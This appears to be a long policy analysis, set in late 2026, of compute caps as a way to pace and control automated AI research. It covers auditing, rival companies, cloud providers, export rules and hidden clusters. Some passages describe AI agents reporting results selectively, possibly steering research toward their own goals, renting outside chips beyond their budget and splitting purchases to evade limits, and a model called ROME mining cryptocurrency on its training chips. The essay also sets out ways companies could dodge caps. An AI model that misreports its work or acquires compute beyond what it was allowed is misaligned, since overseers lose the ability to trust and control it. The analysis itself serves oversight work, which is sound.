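The main argument against using compute budgets for control is that a scheduler can't distinguish safety research from research on making models more capable. A budget cut therefore reduces compute for both, and could leave a company with slower progress and no better idea of how to control its models.

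Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, try to reduce this problem by defining the work that a cap should cover. They want a definition that slows progress when companies cut the covered work, still works when companies reframe their activities, and is simple enough for experts to apply consistently. Counting everything an AI company does would meet all three requirements, but it would restrict safety research and customers' access to models.

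They propose exempting some activities, but would rather wrongly restrict a harmless project than wrongly exempt one that speeds up AI progress. They would also ignore work that needs very little compute, which keeps the number of decisions manageable but lets through the kind of low-compute ideas that Barnett found behind many past innovations.

Exempting safety research might require only slightly deeper cuts elsewhere. Suppose a company halves its R&D compute from 100 units to 50 but lets safety research keep its 6 units, about the share Anthropic reported for July. Everything else then falls from 94 units to 44, a cut of 53% instead of 50%. Teams might relabel other work as safety research, so the company should probably also cap the exemption, for example at twice the current amount. Safety research could then grow to 12 units, and relabelling could hide at most 6 units of other work.

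### What experts expect to limit automated research

Compute is a strong means of control only if research has enough of everything else it needs. Toner and colleagues' report covers a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025. The report lists three possible bottlenecks: tasks that remain hard to automate, a shortage of data from real-world work, and compute. The data shortage mainly affects what AI can do outside AI companies, so it might not slow AI research.

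The report describes four ways automation could develop, and each has different consequences for a compute budget.

In one scenario, AI does more and more of the research, each advance speeds up the next, and human involvement falls towards zero. People would badly need a compute budget then, but it would quickly become a weaker constraint. Another scenario starts the same way, but the acceleration stops because the available compute and other inputs don't produce enough new results to sustain it. Cutting compute would slow the research further, though there would be less reason to do so.

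In the third case, AI automates only some tasks, and the rest limit how fast research can go. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the remaining 10% at their usual speed, research would become only ten times faster, however many chips the company added. The people doing the last 10% would have a great deal of control, because the work would stop without them. In the fourth case, progress keeps creating new kinds of work that AI can't yet do, so people stay central even if research moves very fast.

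The workshop participants didn't agree on which of these is most likely. They also doubted that new evidence would settle the matter soon, because each side can explain away results it didn't expect. If agents fail at a task, for example, people can attribute the failure to a lasting bottleneck or to missing software that someone will write within months.

Agents have since taken over much more of the engineering, but that is consistent with all four possibilities. Their poor results on Epoch AI's open-ended research task, even with thousands of GPU-hours, are better evidence that judgment is still scarce.

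In an older CSET survey of more than 400 AI researchers, respondents also cited talent more often than compute as a limit on which projects they pursued. But those who used the most compute worried more about not having enough, and the leading AI companies resemble them more than they resemble typical academic groups. Respondents were also answering about human talent, which companies can now partly replace with agents.

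If judgment is the scarcest input, moving a few excellent researchers off a project could slow it more than taking away half its chips. I doubt this would work for long as a deliberate control, though. Nobody can measure judgment the way they can count chip-hours, and a new model could suddenly supply more of it.

### When managers depend on agents' reports

If agents run the experiments, analyse the results and write the summaries, managers may learn which projects deserve chips mostly from the agents requesting them. Their decisions about compute budgets would then be less independent of the research than they appear.

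Some decisions about compute depend more on agents' honesty than others. A chief executive can halve a company's total research compute without believing anything an agent has written, and the scheduler will enforce the cut, so people can control the overall pace of research even if agents are dishonest. Controlling its direction requires honest reports from agents, because managers who divide chips among 300 projects need to know what each has found. People also need reliable information to decide when a cut is necessary.

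Agents can distort these decisions without a hidden plan, as their selective reporting in Epoch AI's test showed. Toner and colleagues report that some workshop participants had a more speculative worry, that with less human oversight, agents could steer automated research towards their own goals. An agent could do this within its budget if managers kept funding the projects it recommended.

The other controls in the comparison share the weakness of relying on agents, to different degrees. Someone approving a run relies heavily on the agent's description of it. Measuring loss requires less reliance on agents, because a person can run a finished model on a fixed text and compute the loss themselves.

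Companies can also use compute to get independent information by having people repeat experiments. If the project with 16,800 chip-hours a week set aside 2% for this, people could rerun 42 small experiments. Repeating a single 80-chip run would take nearly 4% of the week's compute. Choosing the experiments at random would make it harder for agents to prepare only the ones they expected someone to check.

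Outside evaluators could also help. Anthropic plans to give several organisations access comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have, and to let them monitor measures such as compute allocation. This will make the budget a more independent means of control only if the evaluators examine raw logs and repeat some of the analysis, because Anthropic's first estimate of how much research AI leads relied partly on Claude's judgment.

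Another useful measure is the ratio of compute for human-designed experiments to compute for AI-designed ones, which Toner and colleagues propose as a sign of how far a company's leaders trust agents' research judgment. The ratio would also show how much of the evidence behind the next budget comes from experiments that no person chose.

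## Does a limit hold when rival companies keep buying compute?

A company can enforce its own compute budget perfectly and still do little to slow AI research as a whole, because the budget doesn't bind its rivals. Suppose company A is three months ahead of company B and both advance at the same speed. If A halves its speed, B catches up after six months and takes the lead. The world's most advanced AI is then three months behind where it would have been, and the delay stays at three months if B continues at full speed. A leader acting alone can therefore delay the most advanced AI by about the length of its lead, while a company in second place can't delay it at all.

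The delay would be longer if B depends on copying A's work, and shorter if B gets the chips that A stops using.

### Chips that move to a rival

Rivals already rent chips to each other. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of the Colossus 1 data centre and part of its sister site from xAI, a competing developer now owned by SpaceX, for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 has the computing power of about 300,000 H100 chips.

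xAI wasn't trying to slow down, and it planned a major expansion of the sister site. But the deal shows where chips can go when one company doesn't need them. Anthropic probably had somewhat more than a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so Colossus 1 would have added up to 30%. If Anthropic used all its compute for research, the function from Tadepalli's model would make that research about 13% faster with human researchers and 30% faster with full automation.

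If a company gave up chips, another would probably take them quickly. Supply was tight in 2026, and Epoch AI reported in May that the price of a GPU-hour had risen by about 30% that year.

### Who uses the world's AI compute

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025 for research, training and inference combined. Epoch converted the 1.9 gigawatts of data centre power capacity that OpenAI had disclosed into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents.

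The world total is less certain because buyers need time to install the chips. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running and OpenAI's share was 11%. If it takes six months, 12 million were running and the share was 14%.

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used about 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute. The AI labs inside Google and Meta probably used roughly another 15%. Google and Meta owned about a third of the world's AI compute, but Google rents much of its share to other firms, and both companies use a lot of theirs to choose the content and ads people see. The five leading developers therefore probably used less than half of the total.

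In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* replaced these rough guesses with estimates and 90% confidence intervals for each of the five developers. The estimates are still very uncertain, especially for Google and Meta. The dataset also leaves out the leading Chinese developers, so it covers only part of an American company's competition.

The leading companies' share of the world's compute is probably growing. Epoch estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of it at the end of 2025, and expected each to roughly quadruple its compute in 2026 while the world total tripled. At those rates, the two would use 20% to 27% by the end of 2026.

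That still leaves a lot of compute for others. An outsider could have matched what OpenAI had at the end of 2025 with roughly a fifth of the compute that the five leaders weren't using. Cost would have been a bigger obstacle than availability, since OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute that year.

### What restraint costs

AI companies reserve compute years in advance under long contracts, and they owe the money whether or not they use the chips. Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, in a securities filing on 2 November 2026 (Fortune, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate.

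Anthropic can meet its commitments to buy compute only if it keeps growing or raises a lot of money. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) notes that the largest labs are planning infrastructure that costs far more than their current profits. A company that slows down and loses customers to a rival with better models may be unable to pay for chips it has already ordered.

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. If research used 60% of that, as Epoch estimated for 2025, leaving half the research chips idle would waste $3 billion a quarter, about five times the operating loss Anthropic reported.

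But Anthropic would owe that $3 billion even if the chips were in use, so by holding back it gives up whatever else the chips could have produced. Serving customers with them brings in money and might leave the company better off for a while. Leasing them to a rival also brings in money but undoes some or all of the slowdown.

Short contracts would make it easier for a company to give up chips if it later wanted to slow down, but they tend to be expensive. Anthropic mainly blamed its operating loss on the cost of short-term computing contracts.

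A company that is unwilling to fall behind could take compute for safety research from its customers instead of from its capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models one lab that divides its chips among capability research, safety research and customers. In the baseline case, moving compute from customers to safety research early on reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. New capabilities arrive on the same dates, and the best rule that also cuts capability research lowers the probability by at most one more percentage point.

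The starting risks are assumptions, and nobody has measured how much each chip-hour of safety work reduces risk, so the percentages are not forecasts. Customers who get slower service might also switch to a rival. Still, the model suggests that a company could put more compute into safety even if competition prevents it from slowing down.

### What leaders proposed in autumn 2026

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. In August, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might slow its most advanced work and hoped rivals would do the same, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development*. An agreement to slow down could conflict with antitrust law, which restricts deals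 between competitors.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps in September. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of ongoing access an employee has, much as government supervisors work inside some banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

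Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, and they have since begun work. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support. The plan concerns access, standards and the pace of progress. Companies could limit the pace by capping research compute or in some other way.

Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). These measures improve oversight but don't limit anyone's research compute.

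In October, Altman described to OpenAI's staff three proposals that the industry had discussed, as The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported. 龙, in *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”*, gives the details:

- An international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would enforce safety standards. Altman favours this one. In 2023, he and two colleagues suggested that such a body might inspect systems, require audits and track compute. Tracking would make a compute cap easier to enforce, but it isn't a cap.
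- The main AI companies would merge or pool their results in an institution like CERN, the European physics laboratory. This would remove the rivalry between them. How much compute they spent on research would still be up to whoever ran the institution.
- The first company to achieve recursive self-improvement would use its economic power to take compute away from everyone else, or "melt" their GPUs. This would limit research compute more severely than any other proposal, but only for the losers. Altman called it clearly bad and said he had included it for completeness.

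Altman said OpenAI would have to decide within a year which of these to promote. He said the first two need large-scale coordination, and that OpenAI could not let competitors gain on it in the meantime.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are also planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027. It would support evaluators inside companies and set rules for reporting incidents. 龙 reports that the companies disagree about whether it should test models itself or pay others to do so. The loss limits that Pachocki suggested in November would restrict models but not research compute.

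### A cap on research compute

Dean and Larsen of the AI Futures Project go further, with a plan that limits research compute directly. Companies would regularly publish how they use their compute, auditors would check the figures, and companies would then move chips from capabilities research to customers and safety work. Dean and Larsen illustrate the change with an invented company:

| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
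|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Capabilities research | 66% | 20% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Classifiers that look for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

They roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They expect this would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to set up something more durable.

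A percentage cap still lets a company increase its research compute by buying more chips. Cutting capabilities research from 66% to 15% of its compute leaves a company with about 23% of its former research compute. If its total compute then grows fourfold a year, its research compute returns to the old level after about 13 months. That is still far less than it would have had without the cap. A ceiling in H100-equivalents would prevent this growth, though companies of very different sizes might struggle to agree on one.

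elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, would ideally combine a cap with a rule that only older models may do research. The cap would slow research immediately, and they expect the rule about models to have better long-term effects.

### What companies would have to agree on

Companies can compare their percentages only if they define capabilities research the same way. Dean and Larsen include any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. Their definition covers experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering training data, training stronger models, and running agents for any of these purposes. Westover and Sheffield would exempt serving customers, partly because outside access spreads both power and information about what the models can do.

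Companies also need to count chips the same way. Epoch AI calculates that one of Google's TPUv7 chips can do about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100. If a company has equal numbers of both and uses all the TPUs for research and all the H100s for other work, research takes up 50% of its chip-hours but 70% of its compute. A company could therefore meet a cap on chip-hours by running its research on its fastest chips.

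The figures companies published in 2026 aren't comparable, because Anthropic's shares for a week in July leave out customers and OpenAI's August figures cover only RL workloads. Anthropic expects its own numbers to change if companies coordinate on pacing.

Under Dean and Larsen's plan, companies might report every two weeks, explain how they converted between chips, and estimate their error rate. They would also describe about 30 projects that they had classified as something other than capabilities research. These would be chosen at random, with larger projects more likely to be picked, so it would be risky for a company to hide a big capabilities experiment by misclassifying it.

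### How relabelling could defeat a cap

A chip can answer a customer, run a research agent and generate training data within the same hour. Some work also belongs to two categories. When a company trains a model on its conversations with customers, the compute that produced those conversations both served customers and helped improve the next model. Dean and Larsen count this compute as capabilities research in the example above, where it accounts for 2 of the 66 percentage points.

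A company could also run its research agents through an ordinary customer account, perhaps a contractor's. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns that public models could do AI research whose results then return to the company. A company could use a rival's public models for its research too. If two companies used each other's models this way, both could honestly record the work as serving customers.

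Moving compute to customers makes this kind of relabelling easier. In the paced example, customers get 51% of the compute. If a tenth of that were really research, capabilities research would use about 25% of the total instead of the 20% the company reported.

Auditors would also have trouble checking how this category is used, because some customers have agreements under which the AI company doesn't keep their text. The proposed logs would contain no transcripts for these customers. An auditor could see that an account used many tokens, but not whether they were used for a customer's software or for developing a new training method.

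Research experiments are harder to disguise as customer service than agents' coding time is, because customers don't normally need a company to train dozens of small models. A company could still call the experiments safety research or product development. Westover and Sheffield suggest that dropping the exemptions for both would make the definition easier to apply, though the cap would then limit safety research too.

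The proposed logs would make some relabelling easier to detect. They would record which agent started each job and whether a model's output was used in training. An auditor could then trace a training dataset back to the chips that produced it, provided the company had logged every step.

### What outside evaluators would need to see

Lifland divides verification into two tasks. Auditors have to check that the compute they can see is used as the company claims, and that the company isn't using any they can't see. Waiting periods for new models need the same checks, because a company could run a forbidden model on hidden chips. Cloud providers' records could help auditors find those chips.

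Dean and Larsen worry most about outside compute and misclassified research, because both can happen without anyone deliberately lying. A team under pressure to meet a cap may choose the more favourable of two plausible labels. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their figures where false statements have legal consequences, such as in financial reports. This would give chief executives and boards a reason to check the labels themselves.

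They argue that the basic reporting system couldn't withstand determined cheating, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a company could report using 15% for capabilities research but use 21%, which is 40% more than the cap allows. That is still well below the 66% in their example, so even imperfect audits could enforce a large cut, though they would be much less useful for enforcing a small one.

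Evaluators also need the right to finish their work and report the result. Anthropic stopped METR's check of its compute allocation midway. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

This conflict may be easier to resolve for a compute cap than for METR's estimate of acceleration. An auditor can confirm, without publishing any experiment's results, that a company used less than 15% of its compute for capabilities research. But rivals would have to trust the auditor, since they couldn't check the logs themselves.

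### Is restraint futile?

Amodei and Altman call for a slower pace while running companies that compete for customers and investors. In the September essay *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but asks why the industry should regulate itself. At the time, Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. An agreement among the leading companies might slow research, but it might also protect their position. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia have made the related argument that regulation would put too heavy a burden on new developers.

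A more basic problem, according to Leicht (2026) in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, is that nobody knows what pacing means or how to enforce it. Leicht still expects governments to try it soon, and fears they will adopt a flawed version if nobody has worked out a better one.

Many people also object that China would catch up. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the US has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) add that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because they would have weaker models to distill from and worse algorithms to steal.

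How much rivals outside an agreement weaken a limit depends on how much they rely on copying the companies inside it. Suppose the companies in the agreement are six months ahead of everyone else and halve their speed. If the outsiders do all their own research, they catch up after a year, by which time the frontier is six months behind where it would have been. If half of the outsiders' progress comes from copying the leaders, the outsiders slow to 75% of their former speed. They then take two years to catch up, and the frontier is a year behind.

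An agreement among all the leading companies can gain much more time than one company acting alone, because the time gained depends on the participants' lead over the strongest company outside the agreement. If Google, Meta and SpaceX stayed out, an agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic might gain very little time.

The five leading developers hold less than half of the world's compute, but an agreement could still be useful because much of the rest runs recommendation systems and other products that have little to do with frontier research. The leaders' share may also rise. In an example from Epoch AI, two companies that together start with 20% of the world's compute and increase their share by a third each year reach 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five.

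If an agreement made the leading companies buy fewer chips, it could stop compute from concentrating among them and leave more for companies outside the agreement. Letting the leaders keep buying chips but limiting how many they use for research would avoid that. However, they would then have more chips that they could switch back to research if the agreement failed.

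## Could cloud providers and chip owners enforce a limit?

An AI company's promise to use fewer chips for research would be easier to trust if someone outside the company could enforce it. Chip owners could enforce it most directly, because they can switch the chips off. But some chip owners are AI developers themselves, and the others know little about what their customers use the chips for.

### Who owns the chips

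Companies often use chips that other companies own. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which about 3.4 million were running. Its AI lab, Google DeepMind, used a little under half of those. Much of the rest went to Google's outside cloud customers, including Anthropic.

Epoch AI gives these median estimates for the five leading developers, with 90% confidence intervals:

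| Developer | Compute used at the end of 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25 to 2.19) | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01 to 2.55) | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84 to 1.72) | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61 to 1.64) | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 (0.55 to 0.70) | SpaceX |

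OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 48% of this compute. Other companies own virtually all of it, so their providers could cut off either company. No one outside Google, Meta and SpaceX could cut off access to most of the other 52%.

A chip maker can refuse to sell these three companies more chips, but it can't switch off the ones they already have. A refusal by Nvidia would hurt Google less than the other two, because about three-quarters of Google's capacity comes from TPUs, which Google designs itself.

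Developers that own chips also rent some. In October 2026, Google was due to start renting 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX for $920 million a month. With that deal, SpaceX rents chips to two companies that compete with its own AI lab.

### What a provider can see

A cloud provider records a customer's name and means of payment when they open an account, and the number, type and data centre of the chips they request. While the chips run, the provider can measure how much power they draw and how much data moves between the machines. It knows how long the job lasted once the customer releases the chips.

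These records are enough to estimate how much computing a customer did. Renting 10,000 H100s for 30 days gives a customer 7.2 million chip-hours. At 40% of their rated speed, the chips could do about 10^25 operations in that time, a tenth of what it takes to train a model with 10^26 operations.

Power use and network traffic give a cloud provider some evidence of what its chips are being used for. In a large training run, thousands of chips work at a steady load and constantly exchange updates to the same model. Chips that serve customers are busier when more people are awake, and machines answering different customers exchange little data with each other. But an agent writing research code uses a model the way a customer does, so its work looks like ordinary customer use. RL training is also hard to classify, because many of its chips are generating a model's attempts at tasks, which resembles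 serving customers.

A cloud provider usually can't tell what a job is for, because it doesn't normally read its customers' programs, and many customers would leave if it did. It also can't easily tell whether a person or an AI agent launched the job, because a request with a valid access key looks the same either way.

Data centre owners may know the least about how their biggest customers use chips. A developer that rents a whole data centre, as Anthropic does with Colossus 1, can run its own scheduler there. The owner would know the number of chips and the electricity bill, but not how the developer divides the chips among projects.

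A provider can enforce a ceiling on a developer's total compute much more easily than a cap on the compute it uses for research. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference in 2025. If its providers had withdrawn a quarter of its chips, OpenAI could have kept every experiment running by serving fewer customers.

A partial exception is that cloud companies also run some OpenAI and Anthropic models themselves and sell access to them. Epoch AI estimates that the chips Microsoft uses for this might equal up to 25% of OpenAI's own fleet, and notes that a developer may be unable to move such chips to research. An agreement could have cloud companies serve more of a developer's customers on chips the developer doesn't control. Limiting the chips it does control would then come closer to limiting its research. The developer would still need a way to stop its own agents from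 using the cloud company's service.

### What the law requires of providers

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed "know your customer" (KYC) requirements for cloud companies, similar to the rules that make banks establish who their customers are. Cloud companies would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and determine whether those customers were using US data centres to train AI models, according to Akin's *Commerce Department Proposes "Know Your Customer" Requirements* (2024). AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* still listed the rule as a proposal in March 2025. Because the rule applied to foreign customers, it would not have limited OpenAI or Anthropic.

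Until the United States tightened its export controls in November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy a restricted chip could legally rent one abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export office, had concluded in 2009 that the export rules did not cover providing computing power through a cloud, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. The law firm Wiley explains this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

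The new rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world if the supplier knows the data centre will provide a "significant" amount of compute to a company whose headquarters or parent company is in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also tells data centres to investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence.

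The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 15,832 units, so the rule applies above about 760 H100s.

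A threshold of 760 H100s would restrict large training runs but still allow many experiments. That many chips would need more than ten years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations, but they could run almost 16,000 eight-hour experiments a week if each used one chip.

The rule also depends on a customer's nationality rather than on how the customer uses the chips, apart from an exemption for commercial recommender systems. It therefore doesn't limit how much research an American developer can automate. But a government that wanted to limit research compute could reuse much of the rule, including the duty to investigate customers and the measure of processing power.

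Congress has considered broader and weaker measures. In January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would write controls on remote access into law (Introl, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). In June, two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department (IANS, *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole*, 2026).

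The EU's AI Act mainly regulates the companies that develop AI models, not the ones that rent out chips. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. The Commission could find it harder to use these powers against a developer that uses a model only for its own research than against one that sells it.

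### Splitting work among providers

OpenAI rents chips from at least three companies, and each sees only the use of the chips it supplies. Suppose a law allowed a developer 100,000 H100-equivalents for research, and the developer used 40,000 at each of four providers. The developer would exceed the limit by 60%, but each provider would see only 40% of the permitted amount.

The BIS rule partly addresses this problem by counting linked data centres together. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites that share resources and workloads over a network as a unified whole. The definition suits training runs because chips training one model have to exchange updates, so splitting a run between unconnected providers would slow it down a great deal.

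Experiments are much easier to split across providers, because the small models don't need to exchange data with each other. A customer with 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected providers would apparently stay below the threshold at every one. Together, the 7,000 chips could run 147,000 single-chip experiments a week.

Someone has to combine the providers' records to find the total number of chips a company uses. Each provider could tell a single authority how many chips each large customer uses and which company owns that customer. The authority could then add up each company's chips without knowing anything about the experiments.

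Such a register would be most useful as a check on a developer's own reports. If providers reported 1.7 million H100-equivalents for a company whose logs accounted for only 1.5 million, auditors would know that 200,000 were missing from the logs. They would still depend on the logs for how the company had used the other 1.5 million.

Shell companies could defeat the register, because an authority can't add up accounts if it doesn't know they have the same owner. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) discusses chip sales to China under licences that already require sellers to identify downstream users. It describes those checks as very difficult in practice, partly because shell companies can hide who benefits. A large American developer would have more trouble hiding its computing use, since its accountants, investors and staff would know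 about a bill for thousands of chips.

### Owned and foreign clusters

A developer that expects limits on rented chips can buy its own. xAI trained its Grok 2 model on 20,000 H100s that it rented from Oracle in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of that year, xAI had about 167,000 H100-equivalents running in its own data centre. Frontier developers are among the few companies that could afford this, and a limit that applied only to rented compute would give them another reason to do it.

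Using foreign data centres is the quicker way to avoid a limit. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes how INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. At roughly 2.5 H100-equivalents each, those chips amount to more than seven times the new US threshold. Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Blackwell chips.

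The BIS rule covers deals like these because it applies to American chips wherever they go. It also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass the chips on. A country without this control over the chips could do much less about work that moved abroad.

Chip smuggling makes a limit harder to enforce. The research firm SemiAnalysis calculates that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). By comparison, OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a US Senate hearing on 3 December that he now believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*.

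Location checks could help find smuggled chips. A trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. A signal travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be no more than about 1,000 kilometres away. But the Indonesian chips would have passed this test while a company in Shanghai was using them. Enforcing a limit on research requires knowing who is using a chip and for what, which a location check doesn't show.

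### Agents with their own accounts

An agent that has used up its company's compute budget might try to rent more elsewhere. In 2026, several companies made it easier for agents to buy services without a person present.

In April, the internet company Cloudflare (2026) began letting agents open accounts, start paid subscriptions and obtain access keys. The payment company Stripe confirms the identity of the person the agent works for, who must accept Cloudflare's terms. Stripe also limits an agent's spending to $100 a month per provider, unless the person raises the limit.

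This keeps a human customer behind the account but doesn't require that person to approve each purchase. Papper's *Announcing Cloudflare Wallets* describes a similar arrangement for payments in stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies tied to the value of an ordinary currency. An account's owner will be able to give each agent a wallet with a spending cap and a list of approved sellers. Agents will be able to identify themselves to sellers but won't have to, so a seller may not know that a buyer is an agent, or that ten buyers are agents of the same company.

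Other services are more directly useful for research. io.net, which rents out GPUs from many different owners, launched a service in March that lets agents start GPU clusters, run jobs on them and add more chips. According to the company's announcement in The Green Sheet's *News from the Wire* (2026), agents can do this without human intervention. The help page *What is Agent Cloud?* gives the example of asking an agent to find the cheapest cluster of four H100s and run a program on it. The service also supports payments through x402, a method of attaching a payment to a web request.

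The default limits would stop an agent from renting much compute. At $1.50 to $3 an hour, $100 buys 33 to 67 hours on one H100. The 238 chip-hours that Modal's agent used overnight would cost about $360 to $710. An agent could pay that within Stripe's default by splitting the work among four to eight providers, if all of them accepted this form of payment. Renting 760 H100s for a week would cost $190,000 to $380,000.

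An agent buying outside chip time would more likely use its company's accounts than its own wallet. OpenAI's researchers typically use thousands of dollars of inference a day, so a few hundred dollars of outside chip time could easily go unnoticed. The work would never pass through the company's scheduler, and the provider would see only a small, paid order.

An agent that had mined cryptocurrency, as ROME did on its training chips, could in principle rent chips without the company's money. There is no evidence that ROME tried to spend what it mined, and the sources discussed here include no public case of an agent secretly renting chips for AI research.

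Identity checks at the provider help mainly after an agent has rented compute, because they lead investigators to a responsible person. The company that runs the agent can do more to prevent the rental. It can cut off the agent's internet access, which makes renting impossible, or it can block connections to outside providers, keep payment details out of the agent's reach and require a person to open every new account.

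### Small experiments and hidden clusters

The 40,000 to 100,000 H100s that trained GPT-4.5 would, with their servers, draw about 58 to 145 megawatts, as much as 46,000 to 115,000 American homes. That training run lasted months, so a provider could discover it from its electricity bill and still have weeks to intervene. An 80-chip experiment draws as much as about 90 homes and can be over in eight hours, so a provider would have to pick it out from thousands of ordinary jobs on the same day.

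Some plans for international agreements accept this and monitor only clusters large enough to train a frontier model. One of them, Plan A, would let researchers publish better training methods, on the assumption that inspectors would monitor every cluster that could use them. On 5 December, backslashN argued on the forum LessWrong that Anthropic's latest figures undermine this assumption. If most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, clusters smaller than the planners expected could produce dangerous models, and perhaps already can.

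How small the clusters could be depends on how long their owners are willing to wait and how fast methods improve. The following times assume that a hidden project gets every published improvement and that efficiency keeps growing sixfold a year:

| When the hidden run starts | Operations needed to match a 10^26 model | Time on 760 H100s | Time on 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10^26 | 10.5 years | 9.6 months |
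| In one year | 1.7 × 10^25 | 21 months | 7 weeks |
| In two years | 2.8 × 10^24 | 3.5 months | 8 days |

The commenter Vladimir Nesov replied to backslashN that the effect on such agreements depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require. Nesov guesses that training Claude Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's strongest models, took 3 × 10^26 operations, and that methods from 2026 have made training about three times as efficient. By these estimates, reproducing Fable 5.0 would still take about 10^26 operations, and matching its successor, Fable 5.2, would take more.

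These are guesses, and even if they are right, inspectors gain only a little more time. If methods improve sixfold a year, they would make up for a threefold difference in about seven months. Another commenter concluded, more modestly, that secret projects are easier than Plan A assumed, so a pause can't last as long. That seems the better reading of the evidence. Monitoring large clusters still gains time, but less than Plan A assumed, and publishing every improvement shortens it further.

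A hidden project could also start from an existing model. A 2025 Epoch AI essay, written with policy staff at Google DeepMind, compared GPT-4o with o1, which had probably received extra reasoning training that used less than 10% of GPT-4o's original training compute. GPT-4o scored 48% on a test of difficult science questions and o1 scored 77%, although o1 also ran for longer on each question. Someone with a copy of a strong model could therefore improve it considerably on a cluster too small to have trained it.

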